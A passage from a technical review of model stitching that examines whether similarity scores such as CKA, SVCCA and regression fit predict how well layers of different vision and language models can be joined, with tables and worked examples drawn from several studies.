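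When a late source layer feeds an early receiver layer, the stitched network repeats layers. Its accuracy is then often high, as Hernandez and colleagues found, but CKA is low because the two layers are far apart. If a study includes many of these joins, they can hide a real relation between CKA and accuracy.

A hypothetical example shows both effects. Two studies each stitch network pairs A and B, once at the same depth and once at different depths. The stitches between different depths skip layers in one study and repeat layers in the other.

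| Join | CKA | Relative accuracy, distant joins skip layers | Relative accuracy, distant joins repeat layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, same depth | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Pair B, same depth | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Pair A, different depths | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Pair B, different depths | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

When the distant joins skip layers, the correlation between CKA and accuracy is 0.95, yet choosing between A and B by higher CKA gives the pair with lower accuracy at both depth settings. When the distant joins repeat layers, the correlation is −0.22, but choosing by higher CKA gives the pair with higher accuracy at both settings.

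To remove the effect of depth, one can compare only joins at the same depths, or calculate a partial correlation. If $r_{sa}$ is the correlation between score and accuracy loss, and $r_{sd}$ and $r_{ad}$ are their correlations with some measure of position, the partial correlation is

$$r_{sa\cdot d} = \frac{r_{sa} - r_{sd}\,r_{ad}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{ad}^2)}}$$

If the KLAS score and the accuracy loss each had a correlation of 0.7 with position, controlling for position would reduce the reported correlation between them from 0.84 to 0.69. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with position, it would fall to 0.16. Sanyal and colleagues do not report these correlations with position, so the reduction could be small or large.

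There are two reasons to expect some effect. The heat maps show that the KL divergence is generally lowest between blocks at similar depths. Accuracy also depends on position, because the source is the smaller and weaker network and a hybrid that uses more of it tends to be less accurate even if the layers match perfectly.

Depth affects another of their tests more directly. They took a list of joins between the tiny and base Swin networks that had worked well, and checked how many each score could recover. KLAS recovered 88.9%, direct-matching error 33.3% and CKA 5.5%, which correspond to 16, 6 and 1 of 18 joins. But the list came from SN-Net's rule, which pairs blocks by position, so the test partly rewards a score for agreeing with that rule.

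In the ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, some similarity scores track how close layers are in depth but not how similar the models' outputs are. Within BERT, regression fit had a correlation of 0.90 with the closeness of layers. Between the last hidden layers of BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds, its correlation with the similarity of their output probabilities was only 0.02. For PWCCA, the corresponding correlations were 1.00 and −0.32. A study that mixed layers from different depths could therefore make either score appear to predict functional similarity very well.

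### Choosing joins between frozen networks

Lin and colleagues kept both original networks frozen in their experiment, which avoids one of the main problems with KLAS. Their method, PARIS, predicts how similar two layers are without running either network on any images. It represents the weights that lead up to each layer as a graph, and a separate neural network learns to predict similarity from pairs of these graphs. PARIS predicts five measures: two forms of CKA, the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours, a distance based on regularised linear regression, and the disagreement between linear classifiers. Lin and colleagues trained 2,000 ResNets and 1,350 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, used half of them to train PARIS, and kept a quarter for testing.

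The stitching test used a fixed receiver and the same 20 possible joins to other networks for every selection method. Each method selected five joins, and only those five got a trained stitching layer. For both architectures and both datasets, PARIS gave the lowest stitching penalty, close to that of trying all 20. It outperformed the KLAS score and an adapted version of SN-Net's rules, although it used no results from stitching experiments.

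This is good evidence that similarity contains useful information about stitching, but the test is fairly lenient. The best of five joins picked at random from 20 will rank between third and fourth on average, so a method can do reasonably well without ranking the joins precisely. The result also doesn't favour any single score, since PARIS learned from five measures, and the disagreement between linear classifiers depends on class labels.

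Depth and architecture do not seem to explain the whole result. One rival method predicted similarity from architectural facts alone, including each layer's depth, its shape and the number of parameters before it. PARIS chose better joins, so the weights must have added useful information.

Predicting similarity more accurately did not always improve the choice of joins. One version of PARIS encodes each layer separately, and another processes both layers together. The joint version was consistently better at predicting the similarity measures, but the separate version chose better joins on CIFAR-10. Beyond some point, reducing errors in the similarity estimate probably would not improve the choice.

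Lin and colleagues' theory makes the same distinction. Let $\delta$ be the true distance between two layers according to some measure, and suppose that the stitched network's error always lies within $\zeta$ of a curve $F(\delta)$ that never falls as distance grows and has a slope of at most $L$. If the predicted distances are wrong by at most $E$, a shortlist that includes the join with the lowest predicted distance satisfies

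$$\text{extra error} \;\le\; 2LE + 2\zeta$$

compared with the best join available. Better predictions reduce $E$ but leave $\zeta$ unchanged. If error rates can be 5 percentage points above or below the curve, choosing the most similar pair may cost up to 10 points, even when one measures similarity perfectly. The theorem assumes that a suitable curve exists. Whether $\zeta$ is small for CKA, regression fit or any other score is the original question about prediction in another form.

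StitchNet and *Deep Model Reassembly*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), also build networks from pretrained parts. StitchNet uses CKA to choose which fragments to join. *Deep Model Reassembly* assembles a network for a single computing budget, whereas KLAS produces a range of hybrids for different budgets. If such a system succeeds, its selection rule can find workable combinations, but the similarity score may not be the reason. Testing this would require also stitching the fragments that the rule rejected, or comparing its choices with random choices and with choices based only on depth.

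### How scores relate to other behaviour

Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark tests more broadly what similarity scores can predict, although none of its six tests involves stitching. One test compares networks that differ only in their random seed, and correlates the similarity of two networks with how closely their output probabilities agree. Another uses networks trained on data with an artificial shortcut, a feature that reveals the label in a controlled share of the examples. A good score should rate two networks as more similar if they learned from equally reliable shortcuts. This test uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a score perfectly separates such pairs from the others.

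The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks.

| Score | Agreement of outputs, BERT | Agreement of outputs, ResNet-18 | Shortcuts, BERT | Shortcuts, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Regression fit | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
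| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

No score did best for every type of model. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Correlations measured on one family of models, such as those Sanyal and colleagues reported for Swin, may therefore not hold for another.

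The scores were much better at detecting shortcuts in the ResNets than at predicting how closely their outputs agreed. This sensitivity to shortcuts can be a drawback for predicting stitching, because Smith and colleagues found that networks that rely on different cues can often be stitched without loss.

The benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, except in its test of layer distance. At that layer, the accuracy of a linear probe on the source already predicts how well a typical classifier will stitch under task loss matching. A similarity score would therefore be most useful at earlier layers, which the other tests leave out.

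## Evidence from large pretrained vision and language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments were small classifiers trained on the same images. Large pretrained models can differ in their data, training objectives and even type of input, so stitching them could fail for more reasons. This should make them a good test of whether similarity scores predict success. However, researchers who map between large models mostly report how closely the mapped activations fit or how well the resulting model performs, and rarely calculate CKA or CCA for the same layers.

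### Small errors at the join, large errors at the output

In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched four vision transformers of 24 layers each. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text. The main task was to classify satellite images into 62 land-use categories, using 14,260 training and 1,612 test images from the fMoW dataset. A linear probe on the final features (the last layer's output) reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2.

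Their usual stitching layer had two linear layers with a ReLU between them, so it could also compute nonlinear functions. They fitted it by direct matching, task loss matching, and final feature matching. Final feature matching trains the layer to make the stitched network's final features resemble the receiver's and, like direct matching, needs no labels.

With SigLIP 2 as the source and DINOv2 as the receiver, direct matching left a distance of about 0.001 between the mapped activations and the receiver's own at the join. By the last layer the distance was much larger, especially for early joins. Mai and colleagues suggest that small mismatches accumulate and grow through the receiver's frozen layers. Final feature matching left similarly small distances at the join, but for early joins it left much smaller distances at the last layer than direct matching did.

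Two stitching layers can therefore fit the receiver's activations about equally well and still lead to very different outputs. We would expect this if the outputs depend on the direction of an error as well as its size. The distances are absolute, so converting them into a regression fit requires knowing how much the activations vary.

The two matching methods also differed in accuracy. When Mai and colleagues trained a new linear probe on the stitched network's final features, accuracy at layer 2 was 46.4% with final feature matching and 29.9% with direct matching. At layer 22, the figures were 50.8% and 47.2%. In the opposite direction, the methods were closer at layer 2, with 51.4% and 49.4%. The study measured fit and accuracy on the same pairs of layers, but it did not include CKA or any other standard similarity score.

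### Task training can fail at early layers

In small networks, task loss matching usually did at least as well as direct matching. But between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, task loss matching did much worse at early layers unless the stitching layer was initialized well. The table shows accuracy on fMoW after task training, with DINOv2 as the source.

| Training before the task | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
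|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching | 33.1% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Final feature matching | 51.7% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, direct matching with a new linear probe reached 49.4% accuracy, but this fell to 33.1% after the stitching layer was trained further on the task. After final feature matching, task training raised accuracy only from 51.4% to 51.7%. Mai and colleagues blame the many frozen layers that the error signal must cross before it reaches the stitching layer. Csiszárik and colleagues had a similar problem in much smaller networks and solved it by starting from the least-squares map.

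The original activations are the same in all three rows, so any similarity score computed from them is also the same, but accuracy at layer 2 ranges from 25.1% to 51.7%. A correlation between similarity and stitched accuracy can therefore depend on how well researchers train the stitching layer, even when the networks and final objective are the same.

Balogh and Jelasity treat a failure of task loss matching as evidence that two networks are functionally different, and the result also makes that inference riskier.

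### The self-stitch control

Stitched accuracy is harder to interpret for pretrained models because neither model has learned the test task. The stitching layer can improve accuracy just by adapting the activations to satellite images. Stitching DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layer 22 gives 71.8% accuracy, which is 1.34 times the accuracy of a linear probe on SigLIP 2, but this ratio is weak evidence about whether the two models are compatible.

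Mai and colleagues therefore built a self-stitch control by inserting the same kind of stitching layer into a single model and training it in the same way. The control has the same extra capacity and training data but no second model. For SigLIP 2 at layer 22, it reached 68.9% accuracy, so most of the apparent gain came from adaptation. The stitched network's accuracy was 1.04 times that of the control.

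The table shows accuracy at layer 22 for each combination they tested. The entries where source and receiver are the same are the controls.

| Source | Into DINOv2 | Into DINOv3 | Into SigLIP 2 | Into CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | 72.0% | 69.0% | 72.4% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 72.2% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| CLIP | 64.0% | – | 62.9% | 60.7% |

Accuracy depends mainly on the source. CLIP gives 61% to 64% with every receiver, and the other three sources give 69% to 72%. This resembles stitching at the last hidden layer. A linear probe on CLIP's final features reached 46.4%, almost the same as for DINOv2, so it did not predict CLIP's lower accuracy as a source. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP discards information that a stronger receiver cannot recover.

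Stitching from SigLIP 2 into CLIP gives 11 points more than CLIP's own control, but stitching from CLIP into SigLIP 2 gives 6 points less than SigLIP 2's own control. This is another difference that a symmetric score such as CKA cannot capture, because its value is the same in both directions.

The control is weaker at early layers. At layer 6, inserting a stitching layer into DINOv2 gave 41.5%, below the 46.7% of a linear probe on the unmodified model. SigLIP 2 fell from 53.5% to 50.5%. A stitching layer that passed on the activations unchanged would have avoided this loss, so the control partly reflects how hard the layer is to train, and a stitched network can beat the control without matching the receiver.

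Mai and colleagues attribute the gains over the controls to complementary strengths in the two models. Their breakdown of predictions gives this some support. With SigLIP 2 as the source and DINOv2 as the receiver, exactly one of the two controls was right on 313 test images, and the stitched network was right on 194 of those. It seldom solved images that both controls got wrong (47 images), and it failed on 40 that both had classified correctly.

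### Linear stitching between vision models

Mai and colleagues also tried a purely linear stitching layer, training it first on the final features and then on the task. The results from this layer test more directly whether the models' activations map linearly.

| Join | DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, linear | DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, nonlinear | SigLIP 2 to DINOv2, linear | SigLIP 2 to DINOv2, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
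| Layer 2 | 26.1% | 51.7% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Layer 6 | 54.3% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 53.8% |
| Layer 10 | 59.5% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Layer 14 | 66.5% | 68.0% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| Layer 18 | 69.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| Layer 22 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The figures for the nonlinear layer from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layers 6 and 10 differ from the 59.8% and 61.1% in the earlier table. Mai and colleagues report both sets of figures without explaining the difference.

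From layer 6 onwards, the linear layer does nearly as well as the nonlinear one, and sometimes better. Wherever both results are available, the linear layer's accuracy is above or within a point of the receiver's nonlinear self-stitch control. For most joins, a linear map therefore gives the receiver almost everything it needs for the task, even though the two models were trained on different data with different objectives.

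The exception is layer 2 with DINOv2 as the source. There may be no good linear map at that layer. Alternatively, training may have failed to find one, since the accuracy of 26.1% is close to the 25.1% that the nonlinear layer reached from a poor start. A regression fit for the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

### Affine maps between language models

Language models allow a stricter test, because a stitched model must predict the next token at every position in a text. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps in both directions between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's activations, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on web text, where lower is better.

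| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M layer 3, Pythia-160M layer 4 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small layer 6, GPT-2 medium layer 10 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 20, Gemma-2-9B layer 33 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, but small differences in loss can be important. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When Gemma-2-9B receives activations from Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rises from 10.6 to 26.6.

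They attribute the gap to the limits of the smaller model. This fits the GPT-2 pair, where the stitched network does about as well as GPT-2 small. It doesn't explain the other two pairs, where feeding the smaller model into the larger one works worse than using the smaller model alone. The map also seems to lose little information, since mapping Gemma-2-2B's activations into the larger model's coordinates and back raised its loss by only 0.01. The larger model's later layers apparently can't use all the information the map preserves.

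After fixing a layer in the smaller model, Chen and colleagues chose the layer in the larger model with the highest SVCCA similarity to it. The table covers only the chosen layers, so it doesn't show whether layers with lower similarity would have had a higher loss.

In further tests, the researchers used the map to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and success varied widely by language. A vector transferred from Gemma-2-2B made Gemma-2-9B answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a vector computed in Gemma-2-9B itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Vectors for more common languages generally transferred better. A single measure of the map's regression fit could not have predicted both the German and Greek results.

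Steering was also the main test in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, by Bello, Das and colleagues (2025). They mapped layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of text. They aimed for similar relative depths, but layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and less than halfway through the larger one. They steered the larger model with vectors transferred from the smaller model and with its own vectors, and compared the effects on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between the effects ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the sets.

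This is good evidence that the map preserves some useful directions, but steering is a much less demanding test than stitching because it only adds one direction to the receiver's own activations, while stitching replaces them completely. Bello and colleagues did not measure the loss of a stitched model or compare the result with a similarity score. They also note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had mixed or negative results when transferring steering vectors with affine maps.

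Their other evidence for a linear relationship is weaker. From each model they took a table of 16,384 feature directions, which a separate network had learned from the activations, and fitted a linear map between the tables. The remaining error had a Frobenius norm of 114, which they consider small. If every direction has length 1, as is common for such features, the whole table has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. The map then explains

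$$1 - \left(\frac{114}{128}\right)^2 \approx 0.21$$

of the squared length. The regression had 3,584 columns to work with, so even a table of unrelated random numbers would allow it to explain about $3584/16384 \approx 0.22$. Bello and colleagues found much larger errors for random matrices, but this could happen simply because those matrices had larger entries.

### Language models with a good fit but poor performance

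*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) directly compares how well a linear map fits with how well the mapped activations work in the receiving model. Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The regression fit was 0.88, and the cosine between mapped and original activations averaged 0.97. They then tested the mapped activations on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Both models read the same 396 prompts, and the mapped activations replaced Pythia-410M's own at layer 16.

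| Activations at layer 16 | Responses containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Receiver's own | 8.8% |
| Mapped from the source | 0.3% |
| Mapped and rescaled | 0.8% |
| Mapped from other prompts | 0.6% |
| Random, with the receiver's usual length | 0.0% |

After the replacement, the receiving model could answer hardly any questions. It did about as badly with activations from the right prompt as with those from other prompts, so it apparently could not use the question-specific information. Removing and reinserting the model's own activations did not change its accuracy, which rules out a fault in the replacement procedure.

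In this case, the regression fit is high but the stitched network does not perform usefully, even though both were measured on the same pair of layers. This is consistent with the error bound for stitched networks, which guarantees little when 12% of the variance is unexplained and the later layers are sensitive to errors.

However, the fit may look better than it was. Zhang and Xin trained the map on activations scaled to length 1, so the figure of 0.88 does not measure the fit to the activations that the receiver uses. The mapped vectors averaged 0.85 in length, compared with 68.7 for the originals. Rescaling them corrected the difference in length, but a map fitted to the original activations might have worked better. The receiver was also weak, answering only 35 of the 396 questions correctly to begin with.

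The contrast with Chen and colleagues' Pythia models may be due partly to the task. A stitched model can predict many ordinary tokens despite errors in its activations, because grammar and common phrases limit the likely options. Those errors are more likely to produce a wrong answer when the answer depends on several facts.

Model pairs with similar alignment can also differ in whether activations transfer between them. In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Cardenas Piepereit (2026) tested activation transfer between three pairs of language models, using criteria fixed in advance. Transfer worked for only one pair, although all three had comparable alignment. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, but the alignment scores did not explain the difference in outcomes.

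Linear fits between language models can be far lower than 0.88. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits linear maps between four models in all twelve directions, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The maps explained 61% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on average. A nonlinear code shared by all four models explained 73%, and did better in every direction. Part of the relationship between the models' activations is therefore nonlinear, and an affine stitching layer cannot reproduce it.

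*SharedSAE* also reports an SVCCA score of 0.34, compared with 0.17 after random pairing. This score measures the similarity of the learned feature directions, not of the activations used in the ridge regressions, so the two results do not test whether SVCCA predicts regression fit.

### Shared activation adapters

Other researchers try to connect many models through one common set of coordinates, so that each new model needs only one pair of adapters. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and then added OLMo-2-7B. These models come from five organisations. Because they split text into tokens differently, the researchers compared activations only at points where a token ended in every model. They took the activations from the layer halfway through each network.

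Every model has its own linear map into the shared space and another out of it. Small nonlinear networks, common to all the models, process the activations on the way in and out, so the full mapping from one model to another is nonlinear. *NinaXander* (2026), another system for combining frozen language models from different families, also uses a nonlinear mapping.

Kim and colleagues tested whether one model, the receiver, could continue another's computation. They replaced the receiver's activations at the last token of a text with activations mapped from the other model, and the receiver's upper layers then predicted the next token. The prediction matched the receiver's normal one in 72% to 88% of cases, which was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two unmodified models agreed with each other. The mapped activations were therefore usable, although replacing activations at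 one token is easier than stitching a whole sequence.

The researchers had first screened the models for similarity. They fitted a ridge regression from each candidate's activations to Llama's and checked how often the mapped activations for a text were closest to Llama's activations for the same text, out of 4,096 possibilities. Every candidate scored at least 90% or at most 5%, and the researchers kept only the high scorers.

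They measured both linear alignment and usable performance only for models that had passed the screen. Feeding activations from the rejected models into the same receivers would show whether a low score predicts failure. Among the accepted models, the score cannot explain much of the variation in performance. After training, retrieval in the shared space was above 99% for every pair on ordinary text, while agreement on the next token varied by 16 points.

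Retrieval is also a much easier test than regression fit. If activations vary equally in 3,000 independent directions and a linear map explains only 10% of their variance, the mapped activations for a text have a cosine of about 0.32 with the correct match. The best of the 4,095 wrong matches will typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so retrieval is almost perfect.

### Anchors and closed-form maps

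The idea of connecting pretrained models without training a stitching layer on the task goes back to work by Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues in 2023. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis, brings together this work and later extensions to vision, language and reinforcement learning. The basic method, called relative representations, describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, or anchors. If $a(x)$ is a model's activation vector for input $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the anchors, its new coordinates are

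$$r(x) = \big(\cos(a(x), a(x_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(a(x), a(x_k))\big)$$

A second model's coordinates use the same anchors but its own activations. If the two models' coordinates agree, a classifier trained on the first model's coordinates can also work on the second's without a stitching layer.

Rotations and uniform rescaling do not affect these coordinates, but unequal stretching does. In the two-neuron example, suppose the receiver's activations are $(10, 1)$ for an input and $(10, -1)$ for an anchor, which gives a cosine of 0.98. In the source with $u/10$ and $10v$, the activations are $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, and the cosine is −0.98. The input and anchor point in nearly the same direction in the receiver and nearly opposite directions in the source, although a linear map can convert one network's activations exactly into the other's. Success with relative representations is therefore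 evidence of closer similarity than linear stitching requires.

Closed-form translation removes some of this restriction by calculating a map directly from $A$ and $B$, the matrices of the anchors' activations in the two models. If the linear map is unconstrained, this is direct matching. If the map can only rotate or reflect, it is the Procrustes alignment $R = UV^{\mathsf T}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^{\mathsf T}B$. In that case, the similarity score and the fit come from the same calculation.

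These methods often join one model's complete encoder to another's classifier or decoder. When the second model contributes only a simple classifier, success is little evidence of whether the two models' middle layers are compatible. Maiorca also covers latent functional maps, which both measure similarity and transfer information between models. Agreement between these two uses would be weaker evidence that similarity predicts transfer than if the similarity score were calculated independently of the map.

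*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested closed-form maps and convolutional stitching layers on self-driving systems. The goal was to replace the perception model, which interprets sensor data, without retraining the part that makes driving decisions. In the hardest case, the new perception model was trained on real driving data and the old one on simulator data. A convolutional stitching layer kept over 91% of the original driving score and cut adaptation time from 22 hours to less than one. The researchers also found that CKA between perception models was higher in later layers. They used this to motivate stitching, but did not test whether pairs with higher CKA gave better driving scores when stitched.

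### The claim that large models converge

The success of many of these maps fits *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which argues that as models become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even across images and text, because the models are all learning about the same world. If this is right, linear maps between models might become more accurate with scale, depending on what kind of similarity is increasing.

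Much of their evidence comes from nearest neighbours. For each input $x$, one finds the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in model $f$, and does the same in model $g$. If these sets are $N_f(x)$ and $N_g(x)$, the score is the average share that they have in common over $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{|N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)|}{k}$$

A high nearest-neighbour score does not imply a good linear map. Suppose the source network has one neuron, with value $t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The receiver has a very large number of neurons, each on only when $t$ is within its own window of width 0.01. With 10,000 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are practically the same in both networks, so the score is close to 1. But the best linear map from source to receiver explains only about 1% of the variance, because a linear function of $t$ cannot rise and then fall as $t$ increases.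 A linear map from receiver to source recovers $t$ almost perfectly.

A low score does not rule out a good linear map either. In the two-neuron example with swapped variances, a linear map fits perfectly in both directions. But distances depend mostly on $u$ in one network and on $v$ in the other, so in a large sample they share only about 13% of each input's nearest neighbours.

Models can therefore converge in this sense whether or not linear stitching between them succeeds. Neighbour overlap could still be a useful predictor if trained models rarely resemble these examples, but testing that would require calculating the overlap for many pairs of layers and then fitting maps between them.

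Results from 2026 suggest that any convergence is incomplete. The linear maps in *SharedSAE* missed much of the variance, and some models did badly in Kim and colleagues' screening test. However, the models that scored well in that test came from several organisations, so models can align well without sharing a developer or a tokenizer.
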